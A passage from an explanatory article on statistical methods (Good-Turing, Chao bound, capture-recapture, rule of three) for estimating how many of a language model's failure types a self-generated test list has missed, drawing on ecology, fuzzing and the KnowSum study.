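The lift also depends on who wrote the comparison questions. In an invented example, a model fails 18% of the questions it nominates, 20% of the questions people wrote on the same topics, and 12% of the ordinary questions it wrote on those topics. Compared with the people's questions, the lift is 0.9, which suggests that the model can't find its weak spots. Compared with its own ordinary questions, the lift is 1.5. This second comparison is fairer to the model because any advantage from its style or choice of subject should affect both sets. The comparison with people's questions is more useful to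 a tester deciding whether to ask the model or a person for questions.

If several writers supply the questions, the tester should record each writer's results separately. Mixing them into one list would dilute self-bias, as it did for Yuan and colleagues, but it would also hide the hit rate of the questions the model wrote about itself. At least one writer should be a person or a program working from documents, because adding more models may not reveal a gap they all share.

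## Estimating how many gaps a list has missed

However many writers contribute to a list, it's only a sample of the failures that their questions could reveal. Ecologists have the same problem with animals. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species only once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give the standard answer, which alternately adds and subtracts these counts:

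$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots = 75.$$

The species caught once or twice provide most of the information about the ones Corbet missed. If a trap has caught many species only once, it has probably narrowly missed many others. The same reasoning works for things other than animals. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's words as species and concluded that he probably knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in his works.

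These methods can be applied to a self-generated probe by treating each type of failure as a species, each confirmed failure as a specimen, and the prompt as the trap. This application is an inference, since none of the works below uses the methods on a model's failures.

### The chance that the next failure is new

Suppose a tester sorts 90 confirmed failures into 40 types. Eighteen types appear once, 6 appear twice, and the other 16 account for the remaining 60 failures.

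To estimate the chance that the next failure will belong to a new type, imagine shuffling the 90 failures and looking at the last one. Its type is new only if no other failure on the list shares it. That is true of 18 of the 90 failures, so the chance is 18/90, or 20%. The 91st failure should have about the same chance. This is the Good-Turing estimate,

$$\text{unseen share} = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of failures. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

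The 20% means that if the tester kept collecting failures in the same way, about one in five of the next few would be of a type not yet on the list. It doesn't mean that the tester has found 80% of the types. The chance of finding a new type is lower per question than per failure, because not every question produces a failure. If the model had a hit rate of 24%, the tester needed 375 questions to collect the 90 failures, and the next question has only an 18/375 chance, or about 5%, of revealing a new type.

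The shuffling argument strictly applies to a list one failure shorter, as Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, point out. This makes little difference with 90 failures, but chance makes a larger one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds however common or rare the types are. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

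$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{n}},$$

which is about 0.55 for 90 failures. The true unseen share could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 75%. This is a worst case, and typical errors are much smaller, with a root-mean-square error below about 11 percentage points. But a tester who wanted to guarantee an error of at most 10 points would need about 2,600 failures.

The estimate treats each failure as a separate draw with the same odds. If the model writes 50 questions in one session, it may avoid repeating earlier ones, which leaves too many types with a single failure. Asking for one question per session would be better. The tester should also count repeated questions before removing them, because the repeats show which types are common.

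### How many types are missing

The chance of finding a new type doesn't show how many types remain. To estimate that number, the tester also needs $f_2$, the number of types seen twice.

Suppose all the rare types are equally likely to turn up, and each appears $\lambda$ times on average in a list of this length. By the usual formula for rare events, the number of types seen once is $\lambda$ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice is $\lambda/2$ times the number seen once. In the example, $6/18 = \lambda/2$, so $\lambda$ is 2/3. The number never seen is then $18 \div \tfrac{2}{3} = 27$. In general,

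$$\text{unseen types} \geq \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{18^2}{2 \times 6} = 27.$$

This is the Chao bound, and it puts the total at 67 or more types, including the 40 already found. It is a lower bound because some types are probably rarer than others, and there can be a great many of the rarest types even if few of them appear on the list.

Suppose 2,000 very rare types together produce 20% of the model's failures. A list of 90 would contain about 18 of those failures, almost all of different types. They could account for all 18 types seen once, with more common types making up the rest of the list. The same list could therefore be missing 27 types or nearly 2,000. The unseen share is about 20% either way, so it is safer to report than the number of missing types.

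*Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues, 2013) reports the same problem in real data. A soil sample of 26,079 bacteria from 2,880 species fitted three constructed communities equally well, although they had 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 species.

They also showed that the Chao bound can rank communities in the wrong order. In one simulation, the bound was almost ten times higher for one community than for another that really had 20 times as many species. The community with fewer species had more that were common enough to appear in a sample. A tester who used the bound to decide which of two models has more failure types could make the same mistake.

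### How the grouping changes the answer

A tester has to decide what counts as one failure type, whereas a biologist can usually tell whether two butterflies belong to the same species. If a model names the wrong river for a small town in Poland and for another in Peru, those errors could count as one type or two.

The table shows how much this matters. It groups the same 90 invented failures in five ways.

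| Grouping | Types found | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen share | Total types, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Every failure separate** | 90 | 90 | 0 | 100% | about 4,100 |
| **Fine** | 70 | 58 | 8 | 64% | 280 |
| **As above** | 40 | 18 | 6 | 20% | 67 |
| **Coarse** | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2% | 13 |
| **All failures together** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

(When no type appears exactly twice, the Chao bound uses $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ instead.)

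Small disagreements about how to group errors into types can change the Chao bound a lot. Suppose a second person decides that two of the six types seen twice each combine two unrelated errors. Splitting them makes 42 types, with 22 seen once and 4 seen twice. The unseen share rises only from 20% to 24%, but the minimum total rises from 67 to about 102.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in real text. It sorts short pieces of text into types by how many words they share. Under the finer of two groupings, nearly every piece was its own type, so the estimated chance that the next piece would be a new type stayed close to 100%. Sorting by shared words also counts paraphrases as different types, which makes the text seem more varied than it is.

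The estimate also depends heavily on how the tester counts failures that don't fit any group. ProbeLLM, the search described earlier, left about 51% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures ungrouped. The estimated unseen share is about 51% if each of these counts as its own type, but zero if the tester drops them, because every remaining group has more than one failure.

The tester should therefore fix the grouping rule before calculating anything, and give the results for a finer and a coarser grouping as well.

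### Comparing two writers' lists

Another estimate uses the overlap between two lists, a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by tagging and releasing one catch, then counting the tagged fish in a second.

Suppose two question writers test the same model. One finds 30 failure types and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. The second writer found 12 of the first writer's 30 types, or 40%. If that writer also found 40% of all the types, then 24 is 40% of the total:

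$$\text{total types} = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60.$$

Together, the writers found $30 + 24 - 12 = 42$ types, so about 18 of the estimated 60 are still missing. The estimate is rough because chance could easily have made the overlap 10 or 14, which would have changed the estimated total to 72 or 51.

The calculation assumes that one writer finding a type doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it. This is doubtful for two language models, which tend to write similar questions and make similar mistakes. Suppose the true number of types is 100. Two independent writers would share about 7, but if both tend to write trick questions about berries, they might share 12. The estimate would then be 60, which is 40 too low.

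The estimate can also be too high. If one writer specializes in history and the other in chemistry, they may share only 6 types, and the estimate would be 120. The tester can avoid this by giving both writers the same topics.

### When the model makes no mistakes

If the model answers every question correctly, there are no types to count, but the tester can still limit how high the failure rate might be. If the model fails a share $p$ of such questions, the chance that it passes $n$ in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

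$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a model that has answered 50 questions correctly in a row could still have a failure rate as high as about 6%. The tester would need about 300 correct answers in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

The rule gives an upper limit. For a best guess, people sometimes use Laplace's rule, which gives $1/(n+2)$, or about 2% after 50 correct answers.

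Both rules assume that the questions are independent. If the model writes 50 versions of "What is the capital of France?", 50 correct answers provide little more evidence than one.

### Estimating undiscovered bugs

Software testers use these methods on a much larger scale. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on millions of generated inputs and looks for crashes. Crashes are rare, so Böhme mainly counts paths, the different routes that inputs take through the program's code. He treats each path as a species, so the Good-Turing estimate is the number of paths seen once divided by the number of inputs. The estimate also gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause the first crash, because he counts a crash as a new species.

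He shows how this works on libjpeg-turbo, a program library that reads images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs tried** | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| **Paths seen once** | 447 | 95 |
| **Paths seen twice** | 70 | 42 |
| **Chance that the next input finds a new path** | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| **Estimated share of paths found** | 77.6% | 97.9% |

After 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, and after 24 hours it had gone only 31 seconds. A tester who relied on these times might have stopped too early or continued too long. The estimates show that there was still a good deal left to find after 12 hours but not much after 24.

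But the Chao bound was probably too high at first. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the bound put the total at about 6,370. After a week, the fuzzer had found only 5,392, and the estimated total was 5,408. The bound assumes that the odds of finding each path stay the same, but this fuzzer changes those odds by keeping inputs that found new paths and building on them. ProbeLLM and the Wikipedia search described earlier also steer towards failures, so estimates from their lists could be wrong for the same reason.

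Böhme then ran the fuzzer ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours each time. For four programs, the estimated number of paths was within 10% of its final value after 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. In one run on libjpeg-turbo, the search seemed to have levelled off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to 2,500 after about 65 hours. Böhme explains that such jumps can happen when a fuzzer guesses a "magic number", a code that a file must contain before the program will process the rest of it. Until then, the estimates do not account for the paths that can be reached only with that code.

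A new prompt could have the same effect on a list of failures. A tester who keeps seeing the same few types might conclude that the list is nearly complete, until a different prompt leads the model to write about something else.

Other formulas give different totals from the same data. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) uses 12 of them. Two versions of a method called the jackknife give totals of about 58 and 70 from the 90 invented failures, compared with 67 for the Chao bound.

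### Estimating what a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a related method to estimate how many theorems and diseases a language model can name. Their procedure, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. The program gives the model the same prompt many times. For theorems, it asked for 20 names 30,000 times.
2. It checks each name against outside sources, such as Wikipedia, and drops the ones it can't find.
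3. It combines different names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras".
4. It counts how many items appeared once, twice and so on.
5. It estimates how many new items would appear if it ran the prompt many more times.

For the last step, let $n_s$ be the number of items seen exactly $s$ times, and let $t$ be the number of extra queries divided by the number already made. The estimate is

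$$\text{unseen}(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} h_s n_s, \qquad h_s = -(-t)^s\, P\!\left(\text{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \geq s\right).$$

The factor $-(-t)^s$ alternately adds and subtracts the counts, as in the butterfly sum, where $t$ was 1. When $t$ is larger, its powers grow rapidly. With $t = 3$, for example, the number of items seen ten times would be multiplied by 59,049. To prevent this, the formula ignores items seen more than $k$ times and multiplies each remaining term by the probability of getting at least $s$ heads in $k$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $1/(t+1)$. Li and colleagues call the method smoothed Good-Turing, while Orlitsky and colleagues call it smoothed Good-Toulmin.

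Li and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 and earlier, with $t = 100$. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Theorems seen | Theorems, estimated total | Diseases seen | Diseases, estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
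| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total. The researchers take such reversals as evidence that ranking models only by the output observed so far can give the wrong order.

They also applied KnowSum to two other tasks. In one, models searched for medical articles and answered questions about them, and the program counted the subject keywords of the relevant articles. DeepSeek-V3's searches found the most keywords (2,260), but GPT-3.5 Turbo's had the highest estimated total (10,367). In the other, models described a use for language models or a dream job for a model. Most models produced about 23% of their estimated total of different answers.

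The researchers conclude that models typically reveal only 20% to 50% of what they know, but in their theorem results, seven of the nine models had named more than half of their estimated total.

Some of the estimates are also impossible. KnowSum estimated Mistral 7B's total at 1,276 for diseases of all kinds, but at 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body, which are a subset of the same list. The estimated totals for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash were higher for theorems alone than for theorems, lemmas, laws and similar items together.

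Such results are unsurprising, because small changes in the counts can greatly change the formula's estimate. With $t = 100$ and $k = 8$, the setting that worked best for most models, each item seen once adds about 7.7 to the estimate, each item seen twice subtracts about 26, and each item seen three times adds about 52.

The researchers checked the method by hiding some of the responses and predicting how many new theorems the hidden ones contained. The predictions were accurate but only went up to $t = 3$. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that no method can predict reliably when $t$ is much larger than a constant multiple of the logarithm of the sample size. For 600,000 theorem names, the natural logarithm is about 13, so $t = 100$ is probably well outside the reliable range.

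To count failures with KnowSum, the tester would have to keep the wrong answers, which KnowSum discards, and sort them by type. Sorting failures would be harder than sorting theorems, because two names for the same theorem lead to the same web page, and no such reference exists for failure types. With only 90 failures, the tester would also be wise to predict no further than the next 90.

### Failures that the prompt never reaches

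Clearer instructions and a higher temperature both raised KnowSum's estimated total, although the model's knowledge had not changed. The method therefore estimates how much a model would eventually produce with a particular prompt and sampling settings, which may be much less than it knows.

Every estimate in this section misses failures on subjects that the questions never cover. Suppose the model in the example has another 100 failure types, all on subjects it never writes about when given this prompt. None of them can appear on the list, so there are still 90 failures, with 18 types seen once and 6 seen twice. The estimated unseen share is still 20%, and the estimated minimum total is still 67. If neither of the two writers covers these subjects, the capture-recapture estimate stays at 60. If the model answers all of its own questions correctly, the extra types don't change the upper limit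 given by the rule of three.

Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers, whose estimates cover only the inputs they can generate. He compares this to a net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh, and to a light trap that misses insects not attracted to light.

The Good-Turing estimate cannot detect questions that the model never produces. If the tester asks the subletting question in 100 fresh sessions and gets the same three items every time, no item appears only once, so the estimated unseen share is zero. That is correct for this prompt, since the next answer will almost certainly contain the same items, but the list still leaves out the lease.

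The unseen share may also differ from what users experience. If the model rarely writes about small towns but people often ask about them, a failure type that seems rare on the list could be common in use. The tester would have to randomly sample real users' questions, with their permission, and count the failures in that sample to estimate how often users would meet a new type.

More questions from the same prompt will bring the estimates closer to the number of types that prompt can produce, but they won't reveal types outside its range. To find those, the tester has to change the prompt or search outside material. If this turns up many types missing from the old list, the old estimate was too low for the model as a whole, even if it was accurate for the original prompt.
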